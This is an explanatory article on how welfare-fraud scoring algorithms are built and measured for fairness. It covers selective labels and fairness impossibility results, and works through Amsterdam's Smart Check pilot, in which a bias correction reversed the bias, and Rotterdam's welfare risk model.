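# What failed public-sector fraud algorithms reveal about specifying contested objectives

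## How benefit-fraud scoring works and how its fairness is measured

Benefit-fraud scoring uses a statistical model to decide which welfare claims an agency should investigate. The model gives each claim a risk score, and investigators look at the claims that score highest. Agencies rank claims this way because they pay far more claims than they can check. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, pays around 24.3 million people. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the department overpaid £9.9 billion in the financial year ending 2026, or 3.2% of its benefit spending. In Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, 24 in every 100 claims were overpaid or underpaid.

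Agencies are still introducing systems of this kind. *Risk-oriented prioritisation* (UWV, 2025), an entry in the Dutch government's public algorithm register, describes a tool that the benefits agency UWV has used since November 2025 to judge whether signs of rule-breaking in a case warrant more investigation.

Several scoring systems have flagged women, migrants or poorer people far more often than others, including at least one from a city that had worked hard to make its system fair. Bad data or unlawful rules explain some of these results. In other cases the problem was the objective, which is the system's purpose as its makers specify it through the outcome the model predicts, the score at which an official acts, and the limits on both. The makers have to express all of these as numbers, and the people concerned may disagree about what the numbers should be.

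### One claim through the system

In the summer of 2023, Amsterdam was piloting a model that scored people applying for social assistance. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's code and documents, and describes how it worked in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Before a person applies, city staff have looked into earlier cases and recorded whether each one deserved investigation. These recorded answers are the labels, and the outcome they stand for, here "investigation worthy", is the model's target. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

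Each old file also supplies features, the facts from which the model predicts. Amsterdam used 15 of them. None stated a person's gender or racial background, but the designers knew that some could act as proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about a protected trait. A postcode, for example, can carry information about ethnic origin. In training, software adjusts how much each feature affects the score until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature added to a score.

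The model calculates a score from the features of each new application. Amsterdam set the threshold at 0.56 and sent any application above it to an investigator. Lowering a threshold catches more errors but also leads to more investigations of people who did nothing wrong, so somebody has to decide how many of those investigations are acceptable for each additional error caught.

A score of 0.56 does not necessarily mean a 56% chance of a problem. More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's old manual process had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on those cases will tend to score beneficiaries as a whole too high unless its developers correct for the difference.

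A flag allowed an investigator to ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings and visit the home, but it did not itself reject the application. Lighthouse Reports describes these investigations as stressful and sometimes traumatising. Its *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, which covers a model for parental benefits, adds that an investigation can leave people without benefits they have a right to. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency replied that wrong selection puts nobody at a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, but this overlooks the harm that the investigation itself can do.

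### Fraud, honest error and overpayment

An overpayment is any money paid above what the law allows, whoever caused it. *Report on Accounts* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives DWP's breakdown of the total. DWP classed £6.8 billion as fraud, which means that the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and DWP suspects this was intentional. It classed £2.0 billion as claimant error, which covers the same failures when DWP doesn't suspect intent. Another £1.1 billion was official error, in which the authorities made a mistake or acted too late.

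DWP can count a case in the first category, fraud, on suspicion alone. Its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that the statistics "are not a measure of proven fraud", whereas a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a claimant does not send the evidence that reviewers ask for and the claim ends, DWP assumes fraud and looks at the case again after four months. It recently began to remove the assumed fraud when people who return to Universal Credit supply the missing evidence, and that change alone lowered the previous year's estimate by £130 million.

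Case workers at the Swedish agency checked a random sample of applications for temporary parental allowance, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child, and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency classed every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, although nobody had established intent. Lighthouse Reports calculated that nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as intentional under this rule. With a cut-off of four days, the figure would be just over 6%.

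Even when the facts of an overpayment are clear, people can disagree about how to classify it. DWP sometimes records a claimant error when a person misreports income from another benefit, although its own records show what that benefit pays. The head of the National Audit Office has argued since 2018-19 that these are official errors. DWP estimates that failure to take account of other benefits led to £62 million in overpayments across the benefits it measured in 2025-26.

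These choices determine what a model predicts. If the label means "the payment was too high", the model ranks people by their chance of an overpayment, and people whose income or household often changes can score high even if they have been honest. The difference between a mistake and deliberate abuse matters a good deal to the claimant. In an April 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, ministers wrote that officials may choose not to punish accidental mistakes, that deliberate abuse in principle brings a sanction, and that the state reclaims overpayments.

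### Selective labels

An agency learns whether a claim was wrong only if someone checks it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty in a study of bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Earlier decisions determine which cases have recorded outcomes, and those cases are not a random sample.

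Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. Inspectors check 300 claims in the first district and 100 in the second, chosen at random, and find 30 and 10 errors. A developer who treats every unchecked claim as correct will calculate error rates of 3% and 1%. A model trained on this data will rate the first district as three times as risky, so more inspectors will be sent there, and their findings will be used in the next round of training.

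Dropping the unchecked claims would fix this example, since both districts would then show 10%, but this works only because the inspectors chose at random. Real officials act on tip-offs, hunches and impressions from interviews, much of which never reaches the file. Statisticians often respond by giving more weight to kinds of cases that officials rarely checked, but this can't help with kinds they never checked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the file records everything the officials knew. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies settings where people also change their behaviour in response to the model, gives an example in which training only on the cases that a policy lets through leads arbitrarily far from the right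 solution.

The same gap limits tests of a finished model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working on small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that the officers made, repayment records showed which was right, but there was no such record when the model would have lent to someone the officers had refused. Benefit files have the opposite gap. They contain a result when the model would clear a claim that officials investigated, but not when it flags a claim that nobody investigated.

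The choice of cases in a random sample doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion, so the sample's error rate estimates the rate among all claims, including those that officials would have passed over. DWP estimates its national totals this way, from 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment. The Swedish data included 1,047 randomly chosen cases and 5,082 that the model had picked. The random cases showed that women did not make more mistakes than men, although the model selected women more often.

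Random checks put people nobody suspects under investigation, and a sample of this size gives little information about small groups. The labels also still depend on an official's judgment of each sampled case. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) raises this problem for crime data. In the statistics it cites, American police forces cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch one group more readily than another, a fairness test on such records can be misleading.

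### Four measures of fairness

Suppose now that the labels are right and an agency scores 1,000 claims in each of two groups. In group A, 200 claims contain the error the agency is looking for, and in group B, 100 do, so the base rates are 20% and 10%. The model flags 200 claims in A and 100 in B, and half of the flags in each group are correct. The claims in this invented example divide as follows.

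| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, error found (true positives, TP) | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged, nothing wrong (false positives, FP) | 100 | 50 |
| Not flagged, error missed (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 50 |
| Not flagged, nothing wrong (true negatives, TN) | 700 | 850 |

Four common measures of fairness use these counts, and each asks for equality between the groups on a different fraction.

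| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (equal under statistical parity) | (TP + FP) / everyone | 20% | 10% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 10% | 5% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| False discovery rate (equal under predictive parity) | FP / (TP + FP) | 50% | 50% |

The model treats the groups alike only by the last of the four measures. An official can point out that half of the flags are correct in each group, but a claimant in group A who has done nothing wrong is 2.25 times as likely to be investigated as a similar person in group B. According to Lighthouse Reports, governments often prefer measures of how reliable the predictions are, while civil rights groups tend to look at who gets investigated.

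An agency also has a practical reason to favour some measures. It can calculate the false discovery rate from the claims it investigated, and the false positive share from those claims plus the size of each group. The false positive rate requires the number of correct claims in the whole group, flagged or not, which the agency's investigations do not reveal. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states that, in general, when outcomes are known only for selected cases ("selective labels"), nobody can determine a measure that conditions on the true outcome without further assumptions. An agency without a random sample can therefore report on predictive parity but has to guess at the burden on honest claimants.

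The false positive share equals the share flagged times the false discovery rate. The false positive rate equals the false positive share divided by the share of correct claims, 1 − p, where p is the base rate. If two groups have the same nonzero false positive share but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

### What the incompatibility theorems rule out

The best-known results of this kind came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to score defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants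 in Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. She showed that, given this difference, ProPublica's finding follows from Northpointe's.

Her argument needs two more quantities. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of real errors that the model misses. Consider a group of N claims with base rate p:

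- The group contains pN real errors, and the model catches TP = (1 − FNR) × pN of them.
- Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the number of false positives is FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
- The group contains (1 − p)N correct claims, so the false positive rate, FPR, is FP / ((1 − p)N).

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

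In the invented example, PPV and FNR are both 50% in both groups. The identity gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 12.5% for group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.5 = 5.6% for group B. Because PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

An agency can still equalise any two of the three. If it keeps PPV equal and lowers group A's false positive rate to group B's 5.6%, it can flag only about 89 claims in group A, half of them wrongly, and will miss 78% of that group's errors, against 50% in group B. Chouldechova similarly found that matching false positive rates this way in the COMPAS data would have meant missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought giving up equal PPV was preferable, at least in some cases. All three measures can be equal despite different base rates if a model never flags a correct claim, because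 its false positive rate is then zero in every group. Amsterdam's first model was far from meeting that condition, since at least a third of its flags were wrong among both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. The result involves three conditions. Calibration within groups means that in each group, 30% of claims with a score of 0.3, for instance, contain an error. One balance condition requires correct claims to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same of claims with an error.

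The core of their proof is short enough to run on the invented groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of errors in it, because 100 claims scored 0.3 contain 30 errors and their scores also sum to 30. Let x be the average score of a correct claim and y that of a claim with an error. Balance requires the same x and y in both groups, so

800x + 200y = 200 for group A, and
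900x + 100y = 100 for group B.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, both groups would give the same equation, which has many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that when base rates differ, statistical parity conflicts both with calibration and with the pair of balance conditions. Even a perfect model would violate statistical parity here, because it would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B. They note that scores from human decision-makers face the same limits.

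The theorems rule out equality on all of these measures at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. They do not imply that narrowing one gap must widen another. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it says it is mathematically guaranteed that less bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" mean more bias in the false discovery rate, statistical parity or both. Suppose an earlier version of the invented model flagged 300 claims in group A, 200 of them wrongly, with group B as before. If the agency then added payroll data that cleared 100 of those 200 people, the gap in the share flagged would fall from 20 percentage points to 10, the gap in false positive share from 15 to 5, the gap in false positive rate from 19.4 to 6.9, and the gap in false discovery rate from 16.7 to zero. All four gaps would narrow without the model missing any more errors.

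How much the theorems limit practice depends on how much inequality people will tolerate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: the smaller the permitted deviation from the three conditions, the closer the data must be to equal base rates or perfect prediction. A practitioner who accepts a gap of a few points has more options. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that slightly looser constraints admit a large set of models that satisfy seemingly incompatible measures. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjusted the outputs of existing models and improved several measures together with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the impossibility results often overstated the practical trade-off. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social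 and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and someone still has to decide how large a gap is tolerable, and on which measure.

### Misspecified and contested objectives

An objective is misspecified when what the system pursues differs from what its makers or the law intended. The developer who counted unchecked claims as correct made this kind of mistake, and nobody has a reason to defend it once it is pointed out. An objective is contested when affected people, officials and courts disagree about it even though they agree on the facts. DWP and its auditor both know that the department held the records of a claimant's other benefits, but they disagree about whose error it was. Likewise, the official and the honest claimant in group A can accept every number in the tables and still want different models. Better data and more testing can uncover a misspecification, but a dispute over the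 objective has to be settled by someone with the authority to decide. The same feature of a system can raise either problem. A proxy for ethnic origin is a misspecification if nobody noticed it. If officials know about it and keep it because it helps them find overpayments, they are taking a position on what the system may do to people, and others may reject that position.

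## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a bias correction that reversed the bias

Smart Check is Amsterdam's name for the scoring model described above, which the city began to design in 2019. The welfare department had visited every applicant at home until 2007, and for some years it had used the Fraud Scorecard, which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint story by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, quotes Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy. He said that more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

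### What the city set out to build

In internal documents obtained by Lighthouse Reports, the city set the goal of investigating fewer applicants and rejecting a higher share of those it investigated. The model also had to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than human caseworkers. In one document, the city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as protecting people from the debt they would owe if they received too much, rather than as catching as many fraudsters as possible.

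A model more accurate than the staff could serve all these aims at once. If the model was no more accurate, the city would have to choose between them, because fewer investigations would mean more undetected overpayments and more debts later.

The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations. Its 15 features included past benefit claims, the applicant's total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out nationality, age and gender, and tried to avoid likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model was the explainable boosting machine described above, with a threshold of 0.56.

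The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the series of human checks that followed a flag. One enforcement officer looked at whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department took the final decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) tells the city's developers that what counts as fair depends on the context. They should first work out which groups a model might harm and how, and then use a decision tree to choose a fairness measure. The main harm from Smart Check was being investigated without cause, so officials chose the false positive share and asked for it to be equal across groups. They decided against the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the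 predictions and too little on the effect on vulnerable groups.

The measure counts everyone in a group, including people whose applications were flawed, so an equal share leaves blameless people at greater risk in the group where flawed applications are more common.

### The claimants' objection

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled its question as "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" After two more meetings, the members were still unconvinced.

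In response to their comments, the city cut the number of variables in the model and dropped some that could introduce bias, including age. But in March 2022, before the first test results came in, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It added that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

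The 3% is roughly in line with the city's own figures. Caseworkers had flagged about 7% of beneficiaries, and if more than half of the investigations found nothing, they found problems with fewer than 3.5% of beneficiaries. Undetected errors would raise that number. But the council could have accepted all the city's figures and still objected, because it disputed whether so small a problem justified scoring every applicant, a question that a bias test couldn't settle.

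Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system and that its members feared another scandal. Their objections were more specific than this suggests. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, which assists claimants, worried that officials could hide behind the system and that its mistakes would be harder to correct. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm. That is fair with regard to the variables, but the city went ahead against the council's main advice, which was to stop.

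### The first model: four measures and two answers

The city tried the first model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

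Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows of the table follow from them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% | Non-Dutch |
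| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% | Dutch |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications with nothing wrong:

- Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0%, so the base rate is 47.0%.
- Non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3%, so the base rate is 59.7%.

The model correctly flagged 20.88% of Dutch applicants and 35.36% of non-Dutch applicants, calculated by subtracting the false positive share from the share flagged. Given the base rates, it therefore missed 55.6% of the Dutch applications that warranted investigation and 40.8% of the non-Dutch applications that did.

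The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four published measures. On the fourth, the false discovery rate, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a larger share of their flags were mistaken. The size of the disparity also depends on the measure. The city had chosen a measure that counts all applicants, and by that measure non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among only the applicants who had done nothing wrong, they were 70% more likely to be flagged.

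These comparisons assume that the labels are correct. A base rate here is the share of applications that city staff judged to be worth investigating, and staff may have been quicker to reach that judgment about non-Dutch people. Suppose that one in ten of the non-Dutch applications labelled investigation-worthy had nothing wrong, and that this proportion was the same for flagged and unflagged applications. The non-Dutch false discovery rate would then rise from 33.3% to 40.0%, slightly above the Dutch rate. This fairly small bias in the labels would be enough to make all four measures show a disparity in the same direction.

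The size of the groups also affects whether these gaps could be due to chance. The smallest groups that reproduce all four percentages are 1,599 Dutch applicants, of whom the model wrongly flagged 219, and 345 non-Dutch applicants, of whom it wrongly flagged 61. With groups of that size, the gap of 4.0 percentage points in the false positive share has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points, so chance might account for it. The gap of 18.0 points in the false positive rate has a margin of 8.8 points and is much harder to attribute to chance. Larger groups would shrink both margins.

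### How the reweighting worked

De Koning's colleagues knew the project would end if they couldn't correct the bias. They changed how much different training cases counted, a technique known as reweighting. An invented set of 1,000 past cases shows the steps.

1. The developers sort the cases by nationality and label, which gives four groups.
2. They compare the labels. In the example, staff had judged 50% of the Western cases and 70% of the non-Western cases to be investigation-worthy, or 54% overall.
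3. They give each group a weight that brings both nationalities to 54%.
4. They train the model again. A case with a weight of 1.5 now counts one and a half times when the software adjusts the scores to match the labels.

| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 400 | 1.08 | 432 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 400 | 0.92 | 368 |
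| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 140 | 0.77 | 108 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 1.53 | 92 |

The city moved its weights in the same directions. The retrained model still had no access to nationality. But suppose non-Western applicants tend to have more addresses on file. In the original data, having more addresses could raise an applicant's score partly because it was common in a group with more investigation-worthy labels. Reweighting gives the two groups the same proportion of such labels, which removes this reason for a higher score.

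The effect on the model's accuracy depends on why the labels differed. If staff had judged non-Western applicants too harshly, the new weights bring the data closer to the truth. If the difference was real, the weights train the model on a false pattern to even out the burden, and officials would have to defend that choice. The city had some evidence on this question, since its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. But city staff also decided which flags were wrong, so a habit of finding fault with non-Dutch applications would have made flags against them look justified.

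The correction worked on the city's own measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had nearly the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. Other gaps remained or grew. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents had already fared worse than other applicants, and that gap widened. A city spokesperson later said that the bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

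Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city on its AI systems, had warned officials about such effects. He wrote to them that equal treatment by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of women with a migration background, or of such women in particular postcodes. Disparities are also harder to detect in smaller groups. If 18% of 1,600 applicants are non-Dutch and half of those are women, the group contains about 140 people. Wrongly flagging 15% of them would produce about 21 cases, too few to reveal most disparities reliably.

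### Was the trade-off guaranteed?

After the reweighting, the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of result mathematically guaranteed. The incompatibility theorems don't guarantee it, as the payroll example above showed, and the first model's figures are another counterexample.

A hypothetical model leaves the results for Dutch applicants unchanged and flags 34.58% of non-Dutch applicants too, with 39.60% of those flags wrong. The false positive share is the product of these two numbers, so it is 13.70% in both groups. The base rates stay at 47.0% and 59.7%.

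| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch, in percentage points | First model | Imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 9.4 |

The gaps in the share flagged and the false discovery rate vanish, and the gap in the false positive rate falls by more than half. The share flagged, the share wrongly flagged and the false discovery rate can therefore all be equal across the two groups despite their different base rates. Those base rates then prevent either the false positive rate or the share of errors missed from being equal too. With 13.70% of each group wrongly flagged, the false positive rate is 13.70 / 53.0 = 25.9% for Dutch applicants and 13.70 / 40.3 = 34.0% for non-Dutch applicants. Errors are also more common among non-Dutch applicants, so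 the same share of correct flags catches a smaller proportion of them, and the model now misses 65.0%.

No sensible official would want to achieve that result this way, because the imagined model finds 21 investigation-worthy applications per 100 non-Dutch applicants, while the first model found 35. The example shows only that more was mathematically possible than Lighthouse Reports acknowledges.

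The widening that Lighthouse Reports observed has a more ordinary explanation. Reweighting gives the model no new information about applicants. It tends to raise the scores of Western applicants and lower those of non-Western ones, so the flags that change are mostly near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain. The added Dutch flags are wrong more often than the existing ones, which raises the Dutch false discovery rate, already the higher of the two. The non-Dutch flags that disappear were also more likely to be wrong, so that group's rate falls. A correction that only shifts scores between groups will often have this effect.

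### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model in a pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while the city's register entry gives April to July. The city had told the public in that entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could pick out the right applications better than a staff member.

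Neither claim held up in the pilot. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag applicants with Dutch nationality than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. For most of the characteristics the city tested, the disadvantage had moved to the opposite group. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to identify an application that deserved investigation.

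The accounts disagree about what caseworkers did during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot lacked its most important comparison. A change in who applied that summer would have affected both the caseworkers' results and the model's, so the city needed both sets of results on the same applications to tell such a change from a fault in the model.

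### Explanations for the reversal

Chance could have contributed a good deal to these gaps. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a 22% higher risk for women would mean it wrongly flagged 17.1% of them, a gap within the range that chance commonly produces. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would fall just outside that range. For nationality, suppose 18% of applicants were non-Dutch and the model's true false positive share was 15% in both groups. A pilot of this size would still show a gap of four points or more in either direction about 9% of the time.

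Chance may also have affected the correction. If part of the original nationality gap was a fluke, weights that removed all of it went too far, and new data would show a gap in the other direction. This doesn't explain the reversal for gender, because the city never adjusted the weights for gender, and the reweighted model still disadvantaged men when the city tested it before the pilot. The disadvantage moved to women only with the new applications, which suggests that the applications, or the way staff judged them, had changed. Women and Dutch nationals were also the groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often.

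The people in the training data differed from those in the pilot. The training cases were all past investigations, so someone had already decided to look more closely at each one. The pilot covered every application, including the many routine ones that no official would have questioned, so its base rate was much lower.

However, a lower base rate alone cannot explain why the bias reversed. When the false positive shares were equal in testing, the different base rates implied a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If those false positive rates had stayed the same while nearly all applications in both groups were correct, each group's false positive share would have been close to its false positive rate, and non-Dutch applicants would again have been worse off. The model must therefore have treated people with correct applications in the two groups differently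 from before, perhaps because routine applications differed from the investigated ones in ways it could not have learned.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for the pilot, which would explain the excess investigations, and that the city could easily have raised it. It considers the reversal less straightforward. A low threshold changes which group is wrongly flagged more often only if the two groups' scores are distributed differently. For example, many blameless Dutch applicants might have scored just above 0.56, while a smaller proportion of blameless non-Dutch applicants scored far higher. The city could check this with the pilot's records. Staff had already examined every application above 0.56, so the city would only need to recount the flags using a higher threshold.

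The evidence depends on trust in the city's numbers. European data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, returning only totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement a first, as far as Lighthouse Reports knows. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, including the original division of cases into training and test sets. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

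### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted to continue the pilot for perhaps another 12 months. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The request was statistically reasonable. Under the same assumptions as before, the city would have needed about 4,300 applications, or eight months at the pilot's pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But during those months, people would have been investigated because of a model that had so far done no better than the staff. The city could have collected the same evidence without those investigations by scoring applications in the background, with caseworkers still deciding whom to investigate and experts rechecking the model's flags as they had before the pilot.

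Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". That is a rather strong description of results based on so few applications. The performance figures gave a simpler reason to stop, since the city had wanted fewer and better-founded investigations, but the pilot led to more investigations with about the same success rate as before. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

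City council members had learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thought the officials' careful protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kinds of profiling the city considered justified. De Zwart also objected to Smart Check's purpose and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to social assistance who had not applied.

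Some people who had worked on the project drew a different lesson. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. This is a serious argument against treating the old process as neutral, but a weaker defence of Smart Check, because in the pilot the model disadvantaged the same two groups and sent more people to investigators. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated and said that the Participation Council had always said so.

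Bodaar, who had hoped for a fairer check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, lists the safeguards against bias in human decisions. A second person checks every decision on an application, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not ask about religion or origin. Such checks can catch a mistake in a single file, but finding a pattern such as the one against women requires comparing results for whole groups. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

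## Rotterdam's welfare model: an objective learned from past investigations

Rotterdam, the Netherlands' second-largest city, had already stopped using its welfare scoring model by the time Amsterdam piloted Smart Check. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored all of its about 30,000 social assistance recipients to help decide whose benefits to re-examine. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model. The city took over development in 2018 and trained a new version every year.

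Some re-examinations involved only bank statements and proof of address, but in others investigators visited the home and reportedly counted toothbrushes. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a story by Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, describes Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill 61-year-old woman whom the model selected in 2021. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The city took more than five months to close the case and found nothing wrong.

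### From 315 features to an interview

The version in use in 2020 and 2021 had 315 features, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*. They included age, gender, neighbourhood, past relationships and money problems, and about 20 of them measured language skills. Another 54 features came from caseworkers' judgments of things like a person's appearance or ability to influence others. Where caseworkers could write a free comment, the software recorded only whether they had written one. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note of praise, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) points out. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their comments would feed a risk score.

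The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, and each sorted people by up to nine yes-or-no questions. The answer to one question determined which came next, so the same trait could raise one person's score and lower another's.

Officials ranked everyone by score and selected about 1,000 people from the top 10% in an average year. A city employee then interviewed each of them and decided whether the benefit was correct. Rotterdam investigated up to 6,000 people a year in total, choosing the others at random or by theme, such as single men in a particular neighbourhood.

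### What counted as a positive case

The developers explained their choice of target in Gemeente Rotterdam's project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018). They wanted to predict unlawfulness, which they defined as receiving more benefit than one is entitled to. They rejected deliberate fraud as the target because the records could not always establish intent. A past investigation counted as positive if the city had reclaimed any money, ended the benefit or adjusted it.

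This rule was broader than the definition. It set no minimum amount, so a small mistake on a form counted as much as years of hidden income. It also did not check whether an adjustment raised or lowered the benefit, so as written it would have counted a case as unlawful even if the investigator found that someone was receiving too little.

The label could also preserve an investigator's mistake. In 2018 the city demanded €6,000 from a man the journalists call Oran, over monthly loans from a relative and the resulting fines. He cleared his name in 2021 after two appeals. Until someone corrected the record, his would have met the definition of a positive case.

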